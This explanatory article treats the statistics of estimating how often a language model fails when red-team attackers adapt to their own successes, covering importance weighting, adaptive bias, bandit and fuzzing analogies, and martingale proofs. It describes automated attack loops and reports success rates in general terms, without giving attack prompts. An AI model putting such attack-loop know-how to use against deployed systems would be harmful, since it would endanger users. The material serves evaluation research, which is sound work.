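# Estimating how often a language model fails when the red team learns from its own successes

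## What is estimated when a red team's finds are weighted?

Red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out what makes it misbehave. To attack a language model, a person or another model sends it a prompt meant to draw out a bad response. A judge, also a person or a model, then decides whether the response counts as a failure. Most attackers look at what worked and try more of it.

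Red teams traditionally collected examples, and many now also report a number, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial. A trial result matters because it estimates something about patients outside the trial, and an attack success rate likewise needs to refer to a stated population. A search for failures does not by itself define that population. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often failures occur.

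The frequency of a failure matters because language models can answer so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, so it produces one harmful output a day on average. An attacker who finds that failure in an afternoon learns that it exists, but almost nothing about how often users will encounter it.

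### The input distribution and the failure probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the question its standard form for language models, under the name low probability estimation. (Webb and colleagues had asked it about image classifiers in 2019.) The set-up needs an input distribution D, which assigns a probability to every prompt, a model, and a yes-or-no property of the model's output. Write f(x) = 1 if the model's response to prompt x is a failure, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the chance that the model fails on a prompt drawn from D:

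p = Σ D(x) · f(x), summed over all prompts x.

The obvious method is to draw n prompts from D and count the failures. That works while p is larger than about 1/n. Below that, the count is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. A precise estimate takes many more than 1/p draws. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes about ten million model runs. Wu and Hilton worked with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small models of one to four layers, and used the model ranking one particular token highest as a stand-in for failure. The work originated at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose companion post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives the motive as worst-case behaviour, so harmful that a single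 occurrence in deployment would be too many.

p depends on D as much as on the model, and researchers have chosen very different D's. Wu and Hilton used random strings, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts. They warned that the resulting probabilities are reference measures and do not estimate how common a failure is in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI sampled real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply.

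The OpenAI work also shows what happens when an estimate ignores D. For comparison, the team used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, without weights to correct for that selection. Among behaviours whose real frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, predictions from representative conversations got the direction of change right 92% of the time, while predictions from the selected prompts were right 54% of the time, close to chance.

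Weighting such prompts requires knowing the probability D(x) of each one, and being able to sample from D is not enough to find it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, count this among the method's drawbacks. D(x) is easy to compute for a string of independent random tokens, because it is the product of the tokens' probabilities, but nobody can compute the probability that the next ChatGPT user types a given paragraph. The method is therefore hard to apply to the distributions of most practical interest, unless the evaluator settles for a fixed pool of prompts with known probabilities.

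### Weighting the finds

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate p while drawing from some other distribution. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) traces it to 1950, when physicists wanted to estimate the chance that a nuclear particle gets through a shield. Hardly any simulated particles do, so the method oversamples the ones that might and gives each a smaller weight to compensate.

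In red teaming, the distribution that the attacker actually draws from is the proposal, q. The importance weight of a prompt is D(x)/q(x). If the attacker tries a prompt ninety times as often as D would produce it, each failure on that prompt counts one ninetieth. The estimate from n draws is the weighted average

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

For independent draws from a known q, the justification takes two lines:

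1. For a single draw, the expected value of f(x) · D(x)/q(x) is Σ q(x) · f(x) · D(x)/q(x) = Σ D(x) · f(x) = p.
2. An average of n terms that each have expected value p also has expected value p.

The q's cancel, so the attacker may use almost any proposal. Wu and Hilton conclude that any attack method can become an importance sampling method if someone can compute the ratios. This is routine for an automated attacker that samples from an explicit distribution, but a human red-teamer has no recorded q from which to compute them.

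As a toy example, suppose prompts come in three types, A, B and C, and the model fails on every prompt of type C and only those. Type C has probability 0.01 under D, so p = 0.01. One attacker draws the types uniformly, while another already suspects C and favours it heavily.

| Prompt type | D | Model fails? | Uniform q | Weight | C-heavy q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | no | 1/3 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 18 |
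| B | 0.09 | no | 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.01 | yes | 1/3 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.0111 |

An attacker that draws uniformly scores 0.03 on one draw in three and zero on the rest. An attacker that mostly draws C scores 0.0111 on nine draws in ten and zero on the rest. Both average 0.01, although their raw hit rates on the same model are 33% and 90%.

The weights on A and B matter when the judge errs, even though the model never fails on those types. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate under an imperfect judge as the share of all responses that are failures it catches plus the share that are harmless responses it flags. At p = 0.01, a judge that catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses raises the expected rate to 0.0199. Weighting does not remove this error, and it can give a single mistake a large effect on the estimate. Under the uniform proposal,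 one false alarm on a type A prompt adds 2.70 to the sum, as much as ninety genuine finds of type C.

### Support, variance and two kinds of correctness

The cancellation in the proof fails wherever q(x) is zero, because the attacker never draws such a prompt. Kim and colleagues state the exact requirement, the support condition: q must be positive for every prompt that has positive probability under D and on which the model can fail. Some texts, such as Llorente and Martino's *Optimality in importance sampling* (2026), require q to be positive wherever D is, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the toy case, an attacker who never draws A or B can still estimate p correctly, but one who never draws C will report zero however many prompts they draw.

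A violation lowers the expected estimate by the D-probability of the failures that the proposal can never sample. The stricter rule is safer because nobody knows beforehand where all the failures are. Kim and colleagues follow it by mixing some of D into the proposal. This is called a defensive mixture, and it also caps the weights.

Two proposals that both meet the support condition can still differ enormously in how far a typical estimate lands from p. For a model that always responds to a prompt in the same way, the variance of the weighted average is

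(1/n) · [Σ f(x) · D(x)²/q(x) − p²].

With 100 draws in the toy case, plain sampling from D has a standard error of about 0.01, as large as p itself. The uniform proposal reduces it to 0.0014 and the C-heavy proposal to 0.0003. The ideal proposal draws only failing prompts, in proportion to D, and has zero variance because every draw returns exactly p. But Llorente and Martino note that the normalising constant of this proposal is the quantity the evaluator wants to know. An attacker can only approach the ideal by finding out where the failures are, which is a statistical reason for a red team to learn from its successes. However, a failing prompt that q almost never draws makes D(x)²/q(x) huge. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the symptom, which is that a few failures carry most of the weight.

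An estimate is unbiased if it equals p on average over repetitions of the whole procedure, and consistent if it converges to p as the number of samples grows. Neither property implies the other. If an evaluator makes a thousand uniform draws in the toy case and keeps only the first, the estimate is 0.03 a third of the time and zero otherwise. It is unbiased but not consistent, because more draws would not improve it.

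In practice, an evaluator may instead know the relative probabilities of prompts under D but not their total. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights rather than by n. Llorente and Martino describe this self-normalised estimator as biased but consistent, and the bias can be very large when there are few draws. After one uniform draw in the toy case, the estimate is 1 if the prompt is of type C and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.33. The expected value is still 0.14 after two draws, though it approaches the true value of 0.01 as the number of draws grows.

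### One prompt from D, or many responses to one prompt

So far we have assumed that the model gives a fixed response to each prompt. Deployed models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one try and not on the next. If r(x) is the chance that a single response to x is a failure, the failure probability becomes p = Σ D(x) · r(x). Kim and colleagues define it this way, as the chance of failure when a prompt is drawn at random and then a response to it is drawn at random.

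Someone who sends one fixed prompt K times and counts a success if any response fails estimates 1 − (1 − r(x))ᴷ, a different quantity that is often given the same name. Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons between the two quantities. In one, an attack scored on the best of 392 responses per prompt appeared to beat an attack scored on a single response. With 392 tries, a prompt that fails 1% of the time yields at least one failure with probability 0.98.

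The repeated-response figure cannot be determined from p alone. A model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest has p = 0.01, and so does a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt. After 392 tries per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one failure is still 1% for the first model but 98% for the second. Angell and colleagues found a similar gap between single and repeated responses when they sent 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on 1.6% of the requests when giving only their most likely response. With 10,000 random responses per request, the share with at least one failure rose to 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen.

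Importance sampling can also be applied to fixed prompts. Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both fix the prompt, sample responses from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. That ratio doesn't involve D, so the result is r(x) for one prompt, and estimating p requires averaging over prompts from D. A red team that searches over prompts wants to estimate p directly, so its weights have to be ratios of prompt probabilities.

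### An attacker that learns

Suppose the toy attacker now responds to results. In round 1 it draws uniformly from A, B and C. If the model fails, the attacker switches to the C-heavy proposal for the next draw, which gives C probability 0.90 and A and B 0.05 each. Otherwise it keeps the uniform proposal. The history is the prompts, responses and verdicts so far, and an adaptive search is one whose proposal depends on the history. A campaign is one complete run from a fresh start.

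The two-line proof assumes that q was fixed before sampling began. Here the round 2 proposal is random because it depends on the round 1 outcome, which the evaluator is also counting. The chance of a hit in round 2 is nine in ten after a hit in round 1 and one in three after a miss. The guarantee in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* covers a fixed number of fresh draws. When a red team follows its own leads, its draws are no longer fresh, and their number may not be fixed either.

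One of Wu and Hilton's samplers works in batches. It uses its measurements from earlier batches to reshape the proposal for the next, and averages the weighted results over all batches, although the identity they give to justify this is for a single q. In the toy campaign, the attacker's two proposals are both known, both cover C, and each gives 0.01 on average when used alone. Does the weighted average over both rounds still equal 0.01 on average when the result of round 1 decides which proposal is used in round 2?

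## Why do raw counts from a search that learns mislead?

The answer depends on what feedback does to the draws. Its effects are plainest in the raw counts, before anyone applies weights.

### The feedback loop

Most automated attacks on language models repeat four steps. The attacker tries a prompt, a judge decides whether it worked, a critic explains why it failed, and the attacker uses that criticism to write the next prompt. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) write this loop as an algorithm in which the attacker receives its last prompt, the criticism and the record of earlier attempts. Their loop stops at the first success or when the budget runs out.

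Any attacker that uses its history changes its proposal from round to round. The proposal in round t, written qₜ(x | history), gives the probability that the attacker tries prompt x, given everything that happened in earlier rounds. Three kinds of attacker fit this notation, but they store the history in different places.

A human red-teamer keeps it in memory and notes, and leaves no record of qₜ.

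A prompted attacker model has the history in its context window, the text it takes as input. The probability that it generates a particular prompt is the product of the prompt's token probabilities, so an evaluator with access to those can record qₜ as the campaign runs.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning gets a reward when the judge reports a failure, and training adjusts the attacker's parameters to make rewarded prompts more likely. Earlier prompts and verdicts affect later prompts only through those parameters. Prompts sampled between two updates are independent of each other given the parameters, but the parameters depend on every earlier verdict.

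Some systems keep the history in a pool of prompts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that alters its prompts, keeps the variants that provoke worse behaviour or add something new, and discards the rest.

Changing the search loop changes the count, even if the target stays the same. Wei and colleagues found 47 vulnerabilities in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Under the same budget, manual experts found 12, fixed attack templates 18, and an older automated method 23. Kang and colleagues kept the models and the criticism fixed and changed only who wrote the next attempt. The success rate was 46.2% when the target's own session wrote it and 63.2% when a separate attacker did. These results are useful for comparing search methods, but in each study the target's failure probability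 under any given D stayed the same.

### Why the overall rate is too high

The toy attacker from the previous section switches to the C-heavy proposal after a hit and otherwise draws uniformly. Two rounds can go four ways:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Probability | Raw hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit | hit | 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.300 | 1 |
| hit | miss | 1/3 × 0.10 = 0.033 | 1/2 |
| miss | hit | 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222 | 1/2 |
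| miss | miss | 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444 | 0 |

The expected raw hit rate is 0.300 + 0.017 + 0.111, or about 0.43. The true failure probability is 0.01.

Most of that gap arises because a uniform proposal draws C far more often than D does. An attacker that drew uniformly in both rounds would average 0.33. Learning adds the remaining 0.09 or so, and it adds more in a longer campaign, where the attacker's hit rate climbs towards 0.77 if it applies the same rule after every round. Collecting more data therefore makes the raw rate more stable, but the rate converges to the wrong value.

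D does not appear in the table, so the expected rate would still be 0.43 if type C had a probability of one in a million under D. An attacker that concentrates on whichever type has just produced a failure also averages 0.43 against a model that fails only on type A, which makes up 90% of D. So the same expected rate can come from a model with p = 0.01 and from one with p = 0.90.

The usual error bar is also too narrow. It assumes independent draws, but each hit makes the next more likely. In the toy campaign, the variance of the hit rate is about 1.5 times what the standard formula gives. Only separate campaigns are independent of one another.

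### Why the rate within one attack family can be too low

Red teams often report a separate success rate for each attack family, meaning a group of prompts that share an approach, such as role-play. These rates might seem less misleading than the overall count, because within a family the attacker chooses only how often to sample. A family that works half the time would then be expected to show a success rate of one half.

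Suppose a family has a true rate of 1/2, and the red team tries it again only if the first try succeeds.

- With probability 1/2 the first try fails, the team moves on, and the recorded rate is 0.
- With probability 1/4 both tries succeed, and the recorded rate is 1.
- With probability 1/4 the first succeeds and the second fails, and the recorded rate is 1/2.

The expected recorded rate is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, even though each try had an even chance of success. The bias arises because a first success leads to a second try, which tends to lower the recorded rate, while a first failure stays in the record at zero. For a true rate r, the same rule gives a bias of −r(1 − r)/2. When r is small, the recorded rate is on average only about half the true one.

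Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved the general result. They had in mind cases such as a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that look promising early on. Their theorem needs two conditions on the rule for choosing what to sample next:

- "Exploit" means that if the rule would choose an option after a poor record, it would also choose that option after a better record of the same length, other things being equal.
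- "Independence of irrelevant options" means that when the rule passes over an option, that option's exact results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, each option's expected average after any fixed number of rounds is at or below its true value. The two are equal only if the option's own results don't affect how often the rule samples it. With only two options, the Exploit condition alone is enough. Many standard methods for balancing exploration against reward satisfy both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always samples the option with the best average so far.

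Nie and colleagues also work out a small case exactly. Two families have true rates μ₁ and μ₂. Each gets one try, and a third try goes to whichever did better, with ties going to family 1. The bias in family 1's observed rate is −½ · μ₁(1 − μ₁) · μ₂. If family 2 always succeeds, family 1 gets the third try only after a success of its own, and the formula gives the −0.125 of the example above. If family 2 always fails, family 1 gets the third try regardless of its own result, and the bias is zero. The bias depends on how much a family's early luck affects its later share of the budget.

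The bias can persist even in a long search. In simulations with three options, Nie and colleagues found that the greedy rule left even the best option's average too low, because after an unlucky start the rule can keep choosing a worse option. A rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried options soon removed the bias in the best option's average, but the averages for the other two could stay too low.

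### How both errors arise in the same data

The overall rate can be too high even when the rate for each family is too low. Suppose two families have true rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and D weights them equally, so the true failure probability is 0.5. Each family gets one try, and a second only if the first succeeds.

| Family | True rate | Expected tries | Expected hits | Expected recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
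| Often works | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.71 | 0.855 |
| Seldom works | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.055 |

Both recorded rates are too low on average, and their mean is 0.455. But if the team repeats the campaign many times and pools all the tries, it gets 1.82 hits for every 3 tries, a rate of 0.61. Pooling gives too much weight to the family that works, because the team tries that family more often. Averaging the family rates avoids this but keeps the zeros from families that the team dropped after one bad result.

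Pooling each family separately over many fresh campaigns recovers its true rate in this example. The family with a true rate of 0.9 averages 1.71 hits in 1.9 tries, which is exactly 0.9. Feedback changes how many tries a family gets, but not the chance that the next try succeeds. Raw rates mislead when hits are divided by a number of tries that itself depends on the hits.

A real red team may not meet Nie and colleagues' conditions. Their theorem requires each option to have a fixed rate, but an attacker that refines its prompts raises a family's rate. A critic can also use a lesson from one family to choose between two others, which violates the second condition. And many red teams want variety, so they leave a family once it has produced a failure. If the team in the first example gives a family a second try only after a *miss*, the expected recorded rate becomes 0.625, which is as far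 above the true rate as the earlier figure was below it.

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the negative bias also depends on deciding in advance which option to measure and when. (A multi-armed bandit is the standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.) Stopping at a high point pushes the average up, and so does picking the best-looking option afterwards. If an attacker keeps trying a family with a true success rate of 1/2 until it first succeeds, the share of successful tries averages 0.69. If a team tries two such families once each and reports the better result, the reported rate averages 0.75. Many red teams do both, so readers can't easily tell whether a published family rate is too high or too low unless the team also publishes its rules for choosing, stopping and reporting.

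Fresh data fixes part of this. After the search, the team can sample new responses to each prompt it found and count failures only among those responses. Nie and colleagues use held-out data of this kind as a simple baseline for their own correction. For a language model, it gives an unbiased estimate of r(x), the chance that a response to prompt x is a failure, for each prompt chosen before the new sampling began. It doesn't estimate p, because the prompts were still selected by the search.

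### Software testers met the problem first

The closest parallel that researchers have studied in detail is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that a "blackbox" fuzzer makes random changes to a fixed set of starting inputs, called seeds. A "greybox" fuzzer also records which parts of the program's code each input reaches, known as its coverage. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and makes variants of it. A greybox fuzzer is therefore an adaptive search that uses new coverage as its signal of success.

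*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows from ecology to answer what testers can conclude from a long campaign in which nothing crashed. An ecologist who has sampled insects in a rain forest can estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a species missing from the sample. In testing, a "species" can be any distinct behaviour of the program, such as running a particular branch of its code. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input shows a new species.

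The standard estimate is the Good–Turing formula, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma machine. Count the species that have appeared exactly once, called singletons, and divide by the number of inputs:

estimated discovery probability = f₁/n.

If five behaviours have each appeared once in 1,000 inputs, the estimate is 0.005. It may seem odd that things already seen can reveal anything about things not yet seen, but for inputs that each show one species the reasoning is short:

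1. If all n inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, every order of the same inputs is equally likely.
2. An input whose species appears only once would have been a discovery if it had come last.
3. The chance that the last input is a discovery is therefore, on average, the share of inputs that are one of a kind, which is f₁/n.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, explains how this bounds the remaining risk. If no failure has occurred yet, a failing behaviour is an unseen species, so the chance of a first failure on the next input can't exceed the chance of seeing something new. The bound covers only the kinds of failure that the detector can recognise, and the same limit applies to a red team's judge.

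Feedback invalidates the first step of the argument because the order of the inputs matters in a greybox campaign, where later inputs are derived from earlier discoveries. Suppose that 999 inputs show a few familiar behaviours and the thousandth reaches new code. Good–Turing gives a discovery probability of 0.001. But the fuzzer then adds the thousandth input to its seeds. If it uses the new seed half the time, and one in ten of the variants reaches more new code, the true discovery probability is at least 0.05, which is fifty times the estimate.

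### How large the adaptive bias is

At first this didn't look like a serious problem. For *STADS*, Böhme ran the greybox fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and reported that the estimation errors were fairly small and shrank as campaigns grew longer.

In greybox fuzzing, the chance of finding any specific error rises as the campaign proceeds. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call the effect of this rise "adaptive bias" in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the true risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate drops below an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach that level.

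To measure this, the team needed the true discovery probability, which a tester normally can't see. According to Liyanage, they modified the greybox fuzzer LibFuzzer to calculate it during a campaign, and built simulations in which they could directly follow the chance of hitting a given bug. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) later reused the study's six programs, which include libraries for fonts, images and compressed files. None of the six had crashed within its first billion test inputs, so a tester would have had good reason to feel reassured.

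The 2018 and 2021 results are compatible, because an estimate can eventually converge to the truth and still be far too low when the campaign stops. Liyanage reports a proof that, under assumptions he considers realistic, adaptive bias shrinks as the campaign goes on.

The 2021 study proposed two corrected estimators, each relying on a part of the search where the distribution doesn't change. The "reset" estimator counts only singletons that have appeared since a recent addition to the seeds. The "mean local" estimator makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for each seed and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer currently picks each seed. This makes sense because the variants of any single seed come from a fixed distribution, even though the choice of seed keeps changing. The mean local estimator treats an unused seed as certain to produce something new. Liyanage reports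 that this estimator almost never underestimated the discovery probability, and Lee and Böhme note that the reset estimator sometimes did.

Local estimates already serve as stopping rules. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) presents a tool that searches for databases on which two queries give different answers. After k consecutive rounds without new coverage, it estimates the chance of progress in the next round as 1/(k + 2), so eight empty rounds give 0.1. Any discovery resets k to zero. However, the tool raises its limit on database size every round, so even an unbroken run of k empty rounds comes from k different distributions. The rule may work well in practice, but the textbook justification for the formula doesn't cover this case.

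### Predicting how a campaign will continue

A tester may also want to know how fast discoveries will come next week. Liyanage found that the discovery probability falls roughly as a power of the number of inputs, so plotting the two on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line. Lines fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained more than 97% of the variation for most programs.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, built a forecasting method on this regularity. It has three steps:

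1. Cut out a stretch of the campaign and shuffle the order of its records. Each piece of code keeps the same total count, but the trend within the stretch disappears, leaving something close to a blackbox campaign that sampled from the stretch's average distribution.
2. Estimate the rate of new coverage from the shuffled data, using the counts of things seen once and twice, and repeat this for many overlapping stretches.
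3. Fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic axes and extend it into the future.

A longer stretch gives a steadier estimate, but the search changes more within it. On week-long campaigns, the method's error was at most a tenth that of the leading extrapolation formula from ecology for four of five programs. The method was also significantly better at predicting when the rate would fall to a chosen target for three of the five, landing 35% to 77% closer to the target. According to the paper, adaptive bias can make standard estimates either too high or too low.

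Shuffling restores the exchangeable order that Good–Turing needs, but it does so by averaging over proposals that differed. The forecast then relies on the straight line continuing. This pattern has been observed regularly in fuzzing campaigns, but no proof shows that it would hold in another kind of search.

### Good–Turing can also overestimate

Lee and Böhme found an error in the opposite direction that feedback does not cause. A single input usually runs many pieces of code, and some of them run only together. In their illustration, 99 inputs have followed short, common paths and left four singletons. The hundredth takes a rare path through about a thousand pieces of code, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021. Good–Turing then gives an estimate of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

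In this setting, the formula estimates the expected *number* of new pieces of code in the next input, which can be far larger than the chance of seeing any new code at all. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. The illustration has three such inputs, which gives 0.03.

Lee and Böhme tested the correction on eight programs, with coverage feedback switched off so that the draws were independent. For each estimate based on n inputs, they ran n more and counted how many reached new code. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, the 425 singletons came from only 59 inputs, and 58 of the next n inputs reached new code. Across the programs, the corrected estimate's median error was about one fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who relied on Good–Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much testing time. With feedback switched back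 on, they combined their count with the mean local estimator and cut its error by up to a factor of ten.

Adaptive bias makes the plain Good–Turing estimate too low, and dependence between pieces of code makes it too high. These errors may partly cancel in a given campaign, but they have separate causes and there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

### Waiting until the feedback runs out

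Another proposal is to let the campaign run until feedback no longer matters much. The suggested signal is that the number of species seen exactly once (singletons) has fallen to the number seen exactly twice (doubletons). *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim from earlier work that, from that point on, there are at least as many singletons as unseen species.

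The earlier work proved this for species that are all equally likely. With 1,000 equally likely behaviours and one per input, the singleton and doubleton counts become equal after about 2,000 inputs, when roughly 271 behaviours have appeared once, 271 twice and 135 never, so the bound holds easily. If there were another thousand behaviours, each with a probability of one in a billion, almost certainly none of them would have appeared. The singleton and doubleton counts would be the same, but 1,135 behaviours would be unseen. The rule's supporters assume that real programs rarely look like this, but this is the case that matters to someone worried about rare failures of a language model.

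*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) had already proposed checking this rule as its next step. Attanayake and colleagues designed the check as a registered report, so they published the plan before collecting the results. On real programs, they will run a greybox fuzzer and a blackbox fuzzer and see whether the two estimates of the total reachable code agree once the counts meet. Because two fuzzers can agree and both be wrong, the researchers will also generate artificial programs in which all the code is reachable, so that the right answer is known.

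Attanayake and colleagues presented the plan in February 2026. No results have appeared since, and the research group's listing still describes what the experiments will determine. For now, the point where the two counts meet is a plausible signal to stop, but the proof covers only one special case.

### From programs to prompts

Adaptive bias has the same statistical structure in red teaming as in fuzzing. If an attacker finds nothing new in its last 500 attempts, that result applies only to the proposals it used in those attempts. The next piece of criticism may lead it to a new family, just as a new seed leads a fuzzer to new code. An estimate of what remains to be found can therefore be too low if it treats the campaign as one fixed distribution.

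The mean local repair applies only to some attackers. An attacker that picks an earlier prompt and alters it by a fixed random procedure works much like a greybox fuzzer, so an evaluator could make a separate estimate for each parent prompt. A prompted model that rereads the whole history before every attempt has no such fixed procedure, and neither does a human. A team using either could still borrow the comparison in Attanayake and colleagues' plan by running the same attacker with and without feedback to see how much difference learning makes.

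A judge may score each response in several categories, as Wei and colleagues' detector does with six, so one bad response can trigger several at once. A counterpart to Lee and Böhme's correction is to count the prompts that produced something new instead of the categories they triggered, which avoids inflating the estimate.

Defining a species is much harder for prompts than for programs. A program comes with a list of its branches, but nobody has a list of the ways a language model can misbehave, so the evaluator has to group the responses, and the choice of groups can determine the estimate. If every differently worded response counts as a separate species, nearly all of them are singletons and Good–Turing gives a discovery probability close to 1. If there are only two groups, harmful and harmless, the estimate drops to zero as soon as each has appeared twice. Responses are also random,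 so a prompt that produced a failure once may not do so again.

Scale also makes it hard to apply the straight-line forecasts to red teaming. Fuzzers can run thousands of tests per second, and the forecasts come from campaigns of up to a billion inputs. A red team that pays for each response from a large model and each verdict on it usually has far fewer data points, and there is no comparable evidence that its discoveries follow a power law.

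But the most important difference is what each probability measures. The discovery probability is the chance that *this fuzzer's* next input shows something new. That is useful to a tester deciding whether to keep going, and to security work in general, where an attacker will pick the worst input on purpose and it hardly matters how often ordinary users send it. The failure probability p is the chance that a prompt drawn from D causes a failure, whether old or new. If a model's only failure is already documented and occurs on one in ten prompts from D, the chance of discovering anything new is zero, but p is 0.1.

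When the prompts come from D itself, for example as a random sample of real conversations, Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next user's prompt will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen. The estimate is the share of prompts whose kind of failure appears only once in the sample. Prompts from an adaptive search can't be used this way, because even with a perfect correction for adaptive bias, the estimate would still describe the attacker's next prompt. To estimate p, the evaluator has to weight each find to match D, which requires a record of qₜ for every round.

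## Can importance weights stay unbiased when each prompt depends on the last?

They can, as long as each prompt's weight is calculated from the proposal in use when the attacker drew it. Under that condition, Delyon and Portier (2018) prove in *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* that the weighted average stays unbiased even when the proposal changes in response to earlier results.

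### The proof, one round at a time

In round t, the attacker draws prompt xₜ from qₜ(x | history). Give the round the score

Yₜ = f(xₜ) · D(xₜ)/qₜ(xₜ | history),

so that a miss scores zero. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any history up to round t. The attacker's rule turns it into one definite proposal, so the expected score given that history is Σ qₜ(x | history) · f(x) · D(x)/qₜ(x | history) = Σ D(x) · f(x) = p.
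2. The answer is p for every history, so the expected score is also p before the campaign begins, when nobody knows which history will occur.
3. The average of n scores, with n fixed in advance, therefore has expected value p.

Step 1 applies the argument for independent draws to a single round. Feedback affects which proposal the attacker uses, but the proposal cancels whichever one is used.

Subtracting p from each score and adding the results gives a running total, Mₙ = (Y₁ − p) + … + (Yₙ − p). Given the history, the expected next change in this total is zero, so the total is a martingale. Martingales are the standard model of a fair game, in which a gambler can choose each bet after seeing all the earlier results without changing the expected winnings.

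The proof holds for almost any way the attacker learns, as long as the proposal for each round uses only results from earlier rounds. The attacker may follow a greedy rule, use a critic or retrain after every verdict.

Unbiasedness requires the target to stay the same. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) uses the same martingale to evaluate classifiers and lets the verdict on an item be random. Its sampler may favour some items over others, but it may not influence the verdict once it has chosen an item. For a red team, every response must therefore be newly generated and depend only on the prompt. Retrying a prompt until it fails and recording only the last response breaks this rule. So does carrying on a conversation in which the target can see earlier attempts, unless the team treats the whole conversation as the prompt.

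### The toy campaign again

The toy attacker's expected score in round 2 is 0.01 whether it hits or misses in round 1. After a miss, it draws uniformly again (1/3 × 0.03 = 0.01). After a hit, it uses the C-heavy proposal, which makes another hit 2.7 times as likely but reduces the score for that hit by the same factor (0.90 × 0.0111 = 0.01).

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Probability | Weighted average |
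|---|---|---|---|
| hit | hit | 0.300 | 0.0206 |
| hit | miss | 0.033 | 0.0150 |
| miss | hit | 0.222 | 0.0150 |
| miss | miss | 0.444 | 0 |

The mean of the last column is 0.0062 + 0.0005 + 0.0033 = 0.01, the true failure probability. The raw hit rate for the same campaign averaged 0.43.

Fixing n matters. If an attacker that draws uniformly stopped at its first hit, its weighted average would have an expected value of 0.0165.

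The support condition has to hold after every possible history. Suppose the attacker stops trying type C after a miss. The expected score in round 2 is still 0.01 after a hit but zero after a miss, so the expected two-round average drops to 0.0067. A ban on repeating prompts also lowers the average, because each failing prompt already found has probability zero in all later rounds.

Feedback inflated the variance of the raw hit rate, but it doesn't inflate the variance of the weighted average. The scores depend on one another but are uncorrelated, because the expected score in round 2 is p whatever happened in round 1. The variance of their sum is therefore the sum of their variances. In the toy campaign, the standard error of the two-round average is 0.0092, slightly lower than the 0.0100 from two uniform draws.

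### What learning costs in a long campaign

Delyon and Portier also prove a central limit theorem. Write V(q) for the variance of a single score under proposal q. Their theorem needs two conditions beyond support:

- V(qₜ) converges to some value V* as the campaign goes on.
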